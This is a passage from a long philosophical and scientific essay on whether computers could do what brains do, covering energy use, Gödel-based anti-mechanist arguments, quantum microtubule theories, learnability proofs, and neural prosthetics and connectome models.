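A human brain draws about 20 watts. The Nvidia H100, a chip that runs many language models, draws up to 700, according to *Quantum Combinatorial Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025). I/O Fund's *Why Nvidia's Next AI Battle Is About Tokens per Watt* gives 1,200 to 1,400 watts for a chip from the newer Blackwell generation and around 2,300 for one from its successor, Rubin, which is the power draw of about 115 brains.

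But watts measure how fast something uses energy, not how much work it does, and one chip can serve many people at once. *More than MACs* (2025) compares energy used per word instead. People converse at about 200 words a minute, and a 20-watt brain uses 1,200 joules in that minute, or 6 joules a word. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the paper counts two tokens to a word. It found that language models on an H100 or similar chip used less energy per word than people. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a range of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per token, depending on the model. At two tokens to a word, that is roughly 0.7 to 14 joules a word, a range that includes the human figure.

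The comparison counts all the energy the brain uses during a conversation, including energy for seeing, hearing and keeping the body stable. *More than MACs* justifies this on the ground that a brain cannot switch those activities off. The comparison leaves out the energy used to train the model and does not assess whether the brain and the model produce equally good words.

Models that reason at length before they answer also use far more energy. *Quantum Combinatorial Reasoning for Large Language Models* puts a typical query to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, at about 0.3 watt-hours, which a brain would use in 54 seconds. A long prompt to o3, a reasoning model from 2025, took over 33 watt-hours, enough to run a brain for more than an hour and a half. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) still found large differences in energy use between models of about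 the same capability, because they generate different amounts of text and use different amounts of energy per token.

So whether the brain or the machine is more efficient depends on the task. Estimates like the half gigawatt are for the power needed to run an artificial network as big as a brain, which a machine doesn't have to do to write a paragraph.

The energy machines use per task is also still falling. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that its Vera Rubin system handled up to 30 times more work per megawatt than the previous system on one large model. No known physical limit requires hardware to use as much energy as it does today. *Photons = Tokens* calculates that current hardware uses at least 10 billion billion times the theoretical minimum energy per token. That minimum appears to cover only the few bits in the finished token, not the calculations that produce it,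 so the real room for improvement is smaller.

### Is digital processing inherently wasteful?

Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026) generalizes the energy objection in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*. She thinks philosophers have spent too long on whether another material could run the brain's processes in principle. She calls a system practically medium independent if it has a formal description that people could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material and that accounts for everything researchers have found the system able to do.

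She thinks today's artificial neural networks meet the first condition but not the second, because they leave out the chemistry. A description that included every relevant molecule might meet the second, but nobody could run it in practice.

She expects no description in between because independence from the material wastes capacity to carry information. A person could, for example, send signals with a forearm. A digital code allows two positions, up and down, and so conveys one bit, the amount of information in a single yes or no. An analogue code uses the whole range of angles and conveys much more with the same arm. It does so by relying on how that particular arm moves, so the code is hard to transfer to a candle or a shoe. Neighbouring angles are also easy to confuse.

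Computer engineers accept the waste because they want to run any program on any machine. They also use energy to keep irrelevant properties, such as temperature, from disturbing the relevant voltages, which is one reason computers have fans. Evolution did not select for that flexibility, and neurons take a lot of energy to build and maintain. Chirimuuta concludes that natural selection would have led brains to use every helpful property of living cells, leaving no clean set of essential properties to copy. Seth makes a similar point using Geoffrey Hinton's idea of mortal computation, meaning computation that cannot outlive the hardware it runs on. Keeping software separable from hardware requires continual error correction, which uses energy.

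This explains well why brains are so unlike computers. It is less convincing as a limit on what computers can do, partly because the second condition is so strict. A machine that did nine-tenths of what a brain does would fail it despite having most of the brain's abilities. Chirimuuta in effect accepts this. She considers human-like intelligence unfeasible on digital hardware, but she means intelligence that includes consciousness and understanding and works by approximating the brain's own procedures. She allows that artificial networks may already have what she calls an alien form of information processing, which people may wish to call intelligence.

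The evidence on how much detail matters is also mixed. Chirimuuta cites a study by Anton Arkhipov and colleagues (2018) in which an extremely simplified model of a piece of visual cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. She also leaves open whether the obstacle is the limited energy available today or a need for energy on a cosmic scale, which no technology could meet. Until someone makes the estimates that would settle this, her argument is only about how much energy is needed.

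Zoe Drayson (2025) accepts that the properties of neurons affect how they process information, but objects that computing means carrying out a formal system, which is not tied to any particular material. Chirimuuta responds by asking why anyone should think the brain carries out a formal system, since evolution did not design it to. Drayson may be correct about the word "computation", but her point cannot show that we would have the resources to build and run a second machine.

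### Hybrid signals and the missing software

In *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, the neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru (2025) accept that brains compute but argue that biological computation differs from digital computation in three ways. It mixes discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous quantities, such as voltages and chemical concentrations. It has no clean boundary between software and hardware. And its limited energy supply shapes what it computes as well as how fast.

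Real neural tissue combines discrete spikes with continuous signals. Some neurons never spike but signal with smoothly varying voltages. Milinkovic cites work from the 1990s showing that such signals can carry more information per second than a train of spikes. Neurons also produce weak electric fields that alter how readily their neighbours fire, without any synapse between them.

On the second difference, a programmer can describe what a word processor does without mentioning transistors. Milinkovic and Aru say that nobody can describe a brain's computation without describing the physical process, because changing the process changes the computation. Closer to Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism* quotes the phrase "the substrate is the algorithm" from their paper. Milinkovic and colleagues have tried to measure how far large-scale brain activity depends on activity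 at smaller scales. They found more dependence in wakefulness than in deep sleep or under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon, although ketamine did not fit the pattern. This suggests that a description of large-scale activity alone misses something about the waking brain, but not that any given ability depends on what it misses.

These arguments do not restrict minds to carbon-based systems. Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* rejects a "biology or nothing" argument and says that a new kind of physical machine might have the right organization. Chandaria and colleagues read the theory the same way. Its proponents also say that digital systems can become more capable, and Milinkovic describes the three features as at best necessary for consciousness. So their case is mainly about experience, though they sometimes extend it to "mind-like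 cognition".

Critics have questioned how much the features explain. The NESS's *Biological vs Artificial Consciousness* (2025) agrees that the brain is hardware and software at once, an idea it traces to the 1970s, but suggests that the limits on energy may be incidental to consciousness. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects that Milinkovic and Aru have not fully shown why the features are essential to consciousness, since they might just be how biology happens to produce it. The blog SelfAwarePatterns disputes the contrast with computers because loading a program changes the physical state of a machine's memory, so a running program is also a configuration of hardware. A computer differs in that someone can reconfigure it quickly. This seems right, and it means that the brain's lack of separate software does not by itself rule out copying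 what the brain does.

### How much detail survives the noise?

The obvious reply to the argument from continuous signals is that people digitize such signals all the time. SelfAwarePatterns gives the example of a digital music recording, which rounds the sound wave to a limited set of values. The rounding does no harm as long as the errors are smaller than the variation already present in the original. Brain activity varies too, with the same task producing a slightly different pattern of firing each time.

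Suppose that a voltage in a neuron can range over 100 millivolts, and that random fluctuations blur it by about 1 millivolt. Although the voltage can in principle take infinitely many values, a receiving cell can tell apart only about 100 levels, so a single reading carries log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. A computer can represent 128 levels with seven binary digits, which is already enough. With eight digits it can represent 256 levels about 0.4 millivolts apart, and the rounding error is at most about 0.2 millivolts, a fifth of the noise. Rounding discards the finer detail, but noise already hides that detail from the receiving cell.

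The same calculation applies to Chirimuuta's forearm. An arm with 100 distinguishable angles carries 6.6 bits, so a digital code needs seven two-position arms to match it. Using one arm instead of seven is a real advantage and a good reason for natural selection to favour the analogue arm, but digital arms can still send the same message.

The reply works only if small differences stay small, but in a chaotic system they grow. If an error of a thousandth of a level doubled at every step, it would exceed a whole level after ten steps. Seth points out that this is why digital simulations of chaotic processes are generally not exact. As with the argument from computable laws, the fair test is whether the computer behaves as the brain might have behaved, not whether it matches one run exactly. A simulation could fail even this test if its rounding errors, unlike the noise, consistently pushed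 in one direction, so a modeller would have to check that greater precision did not change the typical behaviour.

A more serious weakness is that the calculation gives the number of bits in one signal but not the number of signals. If a thought depended on the concentrations of many substances at billions of points in every cubic millimetre, the total amount of data could be unmanageable even if each number were short. The reply from noise can't settle whether a machine would need all that data, because that depends on which details an ability needs. This is Cao's question, and only experiments can answer it, one ability at a time.

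### Objections that concern only consciousness

Some arguments that tie the mind to living tissue are about consciousness rather than abilities. Seth defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems, though not necessarily all of them, are conscious. He distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, which he takes to be about what a system can do. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), he writes that AI systems can reasonably be credited with some form of intelligence, but he doubts that they are conscious. Someone could accept his view and still expect a machine to reason, translate or plan as well as any person.

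*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) ties consciousness even more closely to metabolism. It argues that living neurons wired into a computer would not automatically give the computer meanings of its own if the tissue had lost the self-maintaining organization it has in an organism. On this view, brain tissue alone is not enough for consciousness, but the argument does not rule out the same device sorting photographs or steering a robot.

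Seth's one claim about function is that no silicon part could perfectly replace a neuron, for reasons he shares with Cao. If he is right, an artificial brain built by replacing neurons with silicon parts would behave at least slightly differently from the original, but not necessarily less intelligently.

An argument about consciousness would be relevant to abilities if some ability required consciousness. Seth raises that possibility, but in his example the experience depends on the ability. To feel regret rather than just disappointment, a creature plausibly has to be able to think ahead about the results of its actions and choose between rival plans. He also thinks it plausible that the laws of nature allow intelligence and consciousness to occur separately.

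## Could the brain do something that no computer can?

The case for copying a brain on a computer rests on the assumption that a computer could calculate whatever a brain does. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argue that this assumption is false because people can recognize mathematical truths that no program can prove. If they are right, the impossibility claim holds for digital computers, however large or fast. According to two newer arguments, nobody could find the right program even if everything the brain does is computable.

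### Gödel's incompleteness theorem

A formal system is a set of starting assumptions, called axioms, together with rules for deriving new statements from them. Both are exact enough for a machine to check every step of a proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic leaves some true statements of arithmetic unproved. His proof runs roughly as follows:

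1. Give every statement and every proof in the system its own code number. A claim about proofs, such as "statement 50 has no proof", then becomes a claim about numbers, which the system can express.
2. Use the code to write a statement, G, that amounts to "G has no proof in this system".
3. Suppose the system could prove G. Then G would have a proof, and the system could confirm this by checking it line by line. It would have proved both G and the opposite of G, so it would be inconsistent.
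4. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G. But that is exactly what G states, so G is true.

Adding G to the axioms doesn't solve the problem, because the enlarged system has a new G of its own.

Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. It follows from the reasoning above, which shows that if the system is consistent, then G is true. The system can carry out that reasoning itself, so if it could also prove that it was consistent, it could prove G, which is impossible.

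### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, applied the first theorem to machines:

1. A machine has a limited number of kinds of operation and built-in assumptions. These correspond to the rules and axioms of a formal system, and the truths of arithmetic the machine can produce correspond to the statements the system can prove.
2. If the machine is consistent, it cannot produce the G of its own system.
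3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this G is true.
4. Therefore no machine can do everything a mind can do.

Lucas expected that engineers could build a machine to reproduce any particular piece of mental behaviour, and that machines would outdo people at much of it. But he claimed that no single machine could reproduce every piece, just as there is a larger number than any given number but no number larger than all of them.

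Turing had already objected that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone all machines at once. Lucas answered that he didn't need to, because anyone who says the mind is a machine has to say which machine, and he could then look for its G. Adding that G to the machine produces a different machine with a different G. Even a machine that adds Gs without end must follow some finite rule for doing so, and that rule leads to another G outside the series.

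### Do people know that they are consistent?

Most critics attack the claim that a person can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. A person can go further than the machine only by knowing that the system is consistent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Hilary Putnam made this objection to Lucas in conversation before Lucas had published. Gödel's second theorem implies that people cannot prove their own consistency if they are consistent formal systems.

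Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine can prove its own G, and Lucas's argument doesn't apply to it. Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they withdraw when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. But a contradiction may do no visible harm until someone finds it. Lucas himself mentions early set theory, which rested on common-sense ideas and turned out to be inconsistent. There are also logics in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything, and a machine that used one could sometimes contradict itself without asserting everything.

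Lucas thought that people could have good informal reasons for believing in their own consistency, and might have to assume it to think at all. But having to assume something doesn't make it true. A programmer could also give a machine the assumption that its original system was consistent. Lucas would call the result a new machine with a new G, but a person who adopts the same assumption may have changed in the same way.

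Paul Benacerraf (1967) pointed out that nobody can write down a G without a full description of the system it belongs to. If a formal system describes the human mind, it may be too complicated for any human to understand. People could then be consistent machines that never identify their own G. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help. They might well help construct G, but somebody would still have to know that this enormous system was consistent before declaring G true.

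C. Whiteley (1962) replied by putting Lucas in the machine's position with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. Nobody would conclude that other people have a mental power that Lucas lacks.

Gödel himself was more cautious than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture, he concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas believed that Gödel privately rejected the second option, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* (Krajewski, 2020) also concludes that Gödel's theorems alone do not show that minds are not machines. This seems right, because the argument also needs a premise about human consistency that nobody has established.

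Even a successful argument that the brain can do something no computer can would not show that thinking needs neurons. Lucas allowed that people might one day create a mind without living tissue, by building a very complicated system of valves and relays, the electrical switches of early computers. He would no longer have called it a machine, because nobody could work out from its parts the limits of what it would do.

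### Penrose's version

Penrose defended a similar argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and a new one in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The later version uses the idea of soundness. A sound system proves only true statements, which is a stronger requirement than consistency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows a summary by David Chalmers, which runs roughly like this:

1. Suppose that some formal system, F, captures all my powers of reasoning.
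2. I know that my reasoning is sound. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F.
3. I can therefore see that the G of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove its own G.
5. But if I am F and know it, my reasoning is that of F′, so F′ both can and cannot establish this G.
6. The contradiction shows that no formal system captures my reasoning.

Chalmers thinks the weak point is the claim to know that one's own reasoning is sound. He argues that this claim leads to a contradiction by itself. If he is right, the contradiction is no reason to reject the idea that the reasoner is a machine. The history of mathematics also gives reason to doubt the claim. Drew McDermott cites Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring regions must differ. Eleven years passed before Percy Heawood showed that the proof was wrong.

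Penrose replies that such errors are correctable slips, and that his argument concerns only truths mathematicians regard as unassailable. McDermott finds this too vague. It is hard to see how a reader of Kempe's proof in 1885 could have known it was such a slip.

### The machine mathematics of 2026

Penrose's argument gained much of its appeal from the idea that mathematicians understand why something is true, while computers only follow rules. In 2026 computers began to settle famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve.

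In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). By July a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. That conjecture concerned when a transformation built from polynomials (sums of powers such as x² + 3x) can be reversed. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. In November AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed.

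These models run on digital computers, so a Turing machine could in principle carry out every step of their computation. If finding the Jacobian counterexample took insight, at least some mathematical insight is computable. That leaves less of what mathematicians do for a non-computable process to explain.

The results do not refute the logical argument, though. Lucas had already granted that machines might outdo people at nearly everything except recognizing their own G, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, or of any other theorem with an ordinary formal proof, has no bearing on that exception. Lucas and Penrose never had reason to deny that a machine could find such a proof, because a program that listed every possible proof in order of length would eventually reach it.

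### Quantum states in microtubules

Penrose concluded from his argument that the brain must use some physical process that no Turing machine can calculate, which would make the physical Church–Turing thesis false. He looked for the process in quantum physics. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of different states, such as different locations. Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that superpositions form in microtubules, hollow cylinders that help cells keep their shape. In their account, the microtubules act as quantum computers, and a mechanism involving gravity ends the superpositions and produces consciousness.

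Penrose's proposal requires more than quantum computing, because a Turing machine can calculate anything that a standard quantum computer can, though it may take vastly longer. The proposal also requires superpositions to end in a non-computable way, which goes beyond established quantum theory.

It also needs the superpositions to last. A superposition tends to be destroyed by any interaction with the surroundings that depends on which state the system is in, a process called decoherence. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly this would happen in the brain. When a neuron fires, about a million charged sodium atoms, or ions, cross its membrane. If a neuron were in a superposition of firing and resting, each of these ions would be both inside and outside the membrane, in positions about 10 nanometres apart. One collision with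 a water molecule is enough to destroy an ion's superposition, because the molecule carries away information about where the ion was.

Tegmark considered collisions with water molecules and other ions, and electrical forces from more distant ions. He found that superpositions in neurons and microtubules would typically last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds. The brain processes that matter for thinking take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second. Even the longest of these superpositions would be ten billion times too short for the fastest process.

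Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different superposition from the one in their theory. Their calculation gave 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still at least ten times too short, and they suggested that ordered water and energy supplied around the microtubules might extend this time. *Quantum Models of Mind* argues that their criticism of Tegmark contains a mistake about temperature. In *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), Henry Stapp replied that he had designed his quantum theory of the mind so that decoherence would not disturb the effects it relies on, which are not the effects that quantum computers use. Tegmark's figures therefore count against quantum computing in the brain, but not against every quantum theory of the mind.

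More recent experiments leave the main question open. *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that rats given a drug that binds to microtubules took over a minute longer on average to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. This is some evidence that microtubules play a part in anaesthesia, but it doesn't show that they hold long-lived quantum states, let alone that they do something no computer could calculate. Even if they did, as Chalmers pointed out, engineers might build a device that used the same physics.

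### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that a computer might be able to run a mind even though nobody could find the program. It grants that thinking is a form of computation but claims to prove that producing a human-like program by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the time required grows too fast with the size of the problem for any method to be feasible. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than 10³⁰.

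They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. She can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of situations paired with what people do in them. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and she knows that a suitable program exists within a given length.

The standard she has to meet is low. Suppose that 1,000 behaviours are possible and people might show any of 10 of them in each situation. A program that picked at random would choose a human-like behaviour 1% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program only has to beat 1% by a small margin, and her method need not even succeed every time. In general, if B is the set of possible behaviours and Bₛ the set of human-like ones in situation s, her program A has to satisfy

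Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n),

where n is the length of the description of a situation. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

The proof assumes that a fast learning method exists and derives a contradiction:

1. Take a source of examples, each a string of 0s and 1s with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than chance. Shuichi Hirahara (2022) proved that finding out which is the case is intractable.
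2. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Give it these examples as if the strings were situations and the labels were behaviours.
3. Test the resulting programs on new examples. If one of them does noticeably better than chance, a perfect program exists, and if none does, there almost certainly isn't one.
4. This would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which is impossible. So the fast learning method cannot exist.

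Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the near future will be at best a "decoy" that looks human until someone tests it rigorously. They conclude the same about abilities such as language, reasoning and perception.

The difficulty is in the second step. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that Hirahara's examples need not resemble human behaviour. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with the breadth of human abilities.) The proof allows the examples to come from any source that an efficient program can sample, so a method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on other sources. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every such source, which computer scientists already knew in general terms.

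Guerzhoy illustrates the problem with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Nothing in the proof would change if "human behaviour" became "the right label for an ImageNet photograph", so it would also show that learning to label these photographs is intractable. Yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones.

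Real data have structure that a learning method can exploit. A record of people's chess moves, for example, reflects the rules of chess. Some sources are unlearnable, such as one that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function, but nobody has shown that human behaviour is like this. One possible objection is that people can carry out any procedure, including cryptographic ones. Guerzhoy answers that people have limited working memory and usually need pen and paper for such procedures. If the data include what they write down, learning may become much easier.

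This objection defeats the proof as it stands, but it does not show that human behaviour is easy to learn, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it does. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) later added an argument from evolution. If no physical process could feasibly produce a system with human-level language, then people appeared on Earth by almost impossible luck, unless a widely held assumption about which problems are intractable is false. However, evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour, so this argument works better against general claims of infeasibility than against the particular claim about Dr. Ingenia.

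### Can mathematics describe a brain?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith think that the obstacle is mathematics rather than learning time. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they defend the claim, from a book they first published in 2022, that artificial general intelligence is impossible. They are materialists, and they argue that nobody can obtain a correct model of a brain, not that a computer could never run one. Their reason is that brains and their surroundings are complex systems, which keep evolving, depend on context and never settle into a fixed range of possible states.

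Their argument relies on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases. They borrow an example of a process that isn't ergodic from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, so a stake of $100 becomes an average of about $265 after 20 rounds. But a player who wins ten rounds and loses ten ends up with about $35. The average is high because a few players become very rich.

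Machine learning usually relies on the assumption that future cases will come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life doesn't meet this condition, so good results on past data don't guarantee good results on future cases. They reject the familiar reply that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. The theorem behind that reply applies to a fixed function over a bounded range of inputs, and it doesn't show that training will find the right network.

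Landgrebe and Smith are right about the theorem, but a method with no guarantee of success may still work. People also learn from the past without a guarantee that the future will resemble it. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. So a physical system can cope with a changing world without containing a complete mathematical model of it. Their argument about ergodicity doesn't show why a machine could not do the same.

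Their objections to brain emulation have a similar weakness. They say that a modeller would have to specify the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the brain's surroundings. That would be hopeless, but an emulation needs only the details that affect the ability in question. They reply that intelligence requires the whole system to work, citing the damage done by drugs and neurological disease. These cases show that some changes to a brain disrupt thinking, not that every particle matters. They also object that an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one possible course and could not predict an open environment. But a person's life also follows only one possible course, and people can think without predicting everything around them.

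Landgrebe and Smith also question the test scores that people cite as evidence of general intelligence. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the reference solutions, which suggested that those solutions had been in their training data. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that faulty tests do not show that machines lack the abilities in question.

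They predict that machines will fail when they need symbol sequences absent from their training material. The mathematics of 2026 counts against this prediction, since no training material could have contained a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture before anyone had found one. They could answer that mathematics has fixed rules, whereas a conversation can change direction at any moment. The prediction would then cover only open-ended activities, and people would have to test it on those.

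## How much of a nervous system has been copied or replaced by machinery?

The thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons with chips depends on whether a device can do a neuron's job. Researchers have tried replacing only small parts of a nervous system with real devices. Others have tried to copy whole nervous systems in software, starting with those of worms and flies.

### An electronic neuron in a lobster

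A small cluster of neurons controls the muscles of a lobster's stomach. Crabs have much the same circuit, and *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality* describes how it works. About a third of the 26 neurons in the crab's cluster produce a repeating rhythm with three phases. A pacemaker neuron and two cells joined to it electrically fire a burst, which silences the other neurons that produce the rhythm. Those neurons then fire in turn as the inhibition wears off.

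Attila Szücs and colleagues added an electronic neuron to this circuit in *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms* (2000). They built an analogue electronic device whose voltage rose and fell like a lobster neuron's, and connected it to living neurons through an adjustable artificial synapse that carried current both ways. The researchers had isolated the living neurons from the rest of their network, which disrupted their normal rhythm. Once the electronic neuron was attached and the connection suitably adjusted, the rhythm returned, even when the electronic neuron fired irregularly on its own.

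The device took over one cell's part in the rhythm, and living cells produced the rest. This is direct evidence that electronics can do a neuron's job, but the job was narrow. The electronic neuron exchanged only electrical signals with its neighbours, so it did none of the chemical work that Rosa Cao thinks makes neurons so hard to replace. It also didn't have to learn or grow new connections.

### Devices for hearing and memory

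Surgeons have fitted more than a million cochlear implants. In a healthy ear, sound vibrates a membrane in the cochlea, with high notes at one end and low notes at the other. Hair cells along the membrane turn the vibration into signals in the auditory nerve. The implant does the work of the hair cells. A processor outside the ear splits the sound into frequency bands and tracks the strength of each band. Between 12 and 22 electrodes in the cochlea then stimulate the nerve fibres for the corresponding pitches.

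About 3,500 hair cells do most of this signalling in a healthy ear, so the implant is a coarse substitute. Many wearers can still follow a conversation in a quiet room. Robert Shannon and colleagues helped to explain this in *Speech Recognition with Primarily Temporal Cues* (1995). They removed almost all the pitch detail from recorded speech and kept only the changing loudness of a few broad frequency bands. People with normal hearing could recognize most of the words in simple sentences from only three bands. Implant wearers have difficulty with music and with speech in a noisy room because both depend on finer detail. How exact a replacement has to be therefore depends on what the person wants to do with it.

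The wearer's auditory nerve and brain, not the cochlear implant, recognize words, usually after months of getting used to the new signals.

A memory device works deeper in the brain, in the hippocampus, which helps people form memories. There, a region called CA3 sends signals to another called CA1. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, worked with people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in the hippocampus for medical reasons. Each patient looked at a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. The researchers recorded neurons in both regions and fitted a mathematical model that predicted CA1's firing from CA3's. In later trials, they stimulated CA1 in the predicted pattern while the patient looked at the picture. Short-term memory improved by 37%, and performance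 on a later recognition test improved by 35%.

These patients kept their own hippocampus, so the device only assisted it. Theodore Berger and colleagues had come closer to replacement in *A cortical neural prosthesis for restoring and enhancing memory* (2011). They gave rats a drug that blocked transmission between neurons in the hippocampus, which made them worse at remembering which lever they had just seen. Stimulation based on the same kind of model improved their performance again. In both experiments the device took over at most one step, the conversion of CA3's signals into CA1's. Living tissue still had to perceive the picture or the lever, keep the memory and use it.

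### How complicated is a single neuron?

A more demanding replacement would respond as a neuron does to any pattern of input. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London estimated how complicated such a replacement would be. They fed random signals into the synapses of a detailed computer model of a large neuron from a rat's cortex, and trained artificial neural networks to predict to the millisecond when the model would fire. An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result.

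A good match required a network with five to eight layers. One successful network had seven layers of 128 units, or about 900 units for one neuron. Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, channels in the cell's membrane that allow neighbouring inputs on a dendrite to reinforce each other. When the researchers removed these receptors from the neuron model, a network with a single layer between input and output was enough.

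A cortical neuron is evidently much more complex than the single adding unit engineers usually model it as. But a modest number of layers of adding and multiplying reproduced the firing of a computer model of one very closely. The main limitation is that the experiment could not test anything the computer model left out, such as the slow changes in a neuron as an animal learns.

### A whole fly brain made of simple neurons

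Models of whole brains usually leave out the structure that made Beniaguev's neuron complicated. The leaky integrate-and-fire model treats a neuron as a point with one voltage. Incoming spikes push the voltage up or down, and it leaks back towards a resting value. If it reaches a threshold first, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. Two equations describe this:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

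dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the voltage and g is the input from other neurons. The input fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds, while the voltage responds more slowly, with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. When a neuron fires, g jumps in each cell it connects to by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between them, up if the neuron is excitatory and down if it is inhibitory.

The values come from *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024), which applies this model to the brain of an adult fruit fly. The neurons rest at −52 millivolts and fire at −45, so the voltage has to rise by 7 millivolts. Because the input fades quickly, a jump in g raises the voltage by at most about 16% of the jump's size. A single spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through at least about 160 synapses, since 160 × 0.275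 × 0.16 is about 7. A weaker connection needs several spikes close together.

The model contained about 127,400 neurons. Its wiring came from FlyWire, a connectome, or map of neurons and their connections, of a female fly. Shiu and colleagues used predictions of which signalling chemical each neuron releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. The model's one free parameter was the 0.275 millivolts per synapse, and they took all other values from earlier research. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that Shiu's team set this parameter so that strong activity in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would produce about 80% of the maximum firing in MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the feeding tube.

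To test the model, Shiu and colleagues activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, first in the model and then in real flies genetically modified so that light made the chosen cells fire. The model predicted that 11 types would trigger the feeding movement, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did. The model was therefore right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but most neurons have nothing to do with feeding, so guessing "no" every time would have been right for 92, or 87%. The model found 10 of the 14 types that trigger the movement.

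MN9's response depended on which connections were strong and which were weak, not only on the network's size and overall mix of strengths. With the fly's own connection strengths, activating the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every run. After Shiu and colleagues shuffled the strengths at random, MN9 fired in only 1 run out of 100.

The model also predicted that a little-understood class of taste neurons suppresses feeding movements, an effect nobody had described. Researchers had thought these neurons made food attractive. The model predicted too that these neurons would not stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar, but that neurons for bitter tastes would. Experiments on flies confirmed both predictions. The model also identified the main neurons in a separate circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, although nobody had adjusted its free parameter for that circuit.

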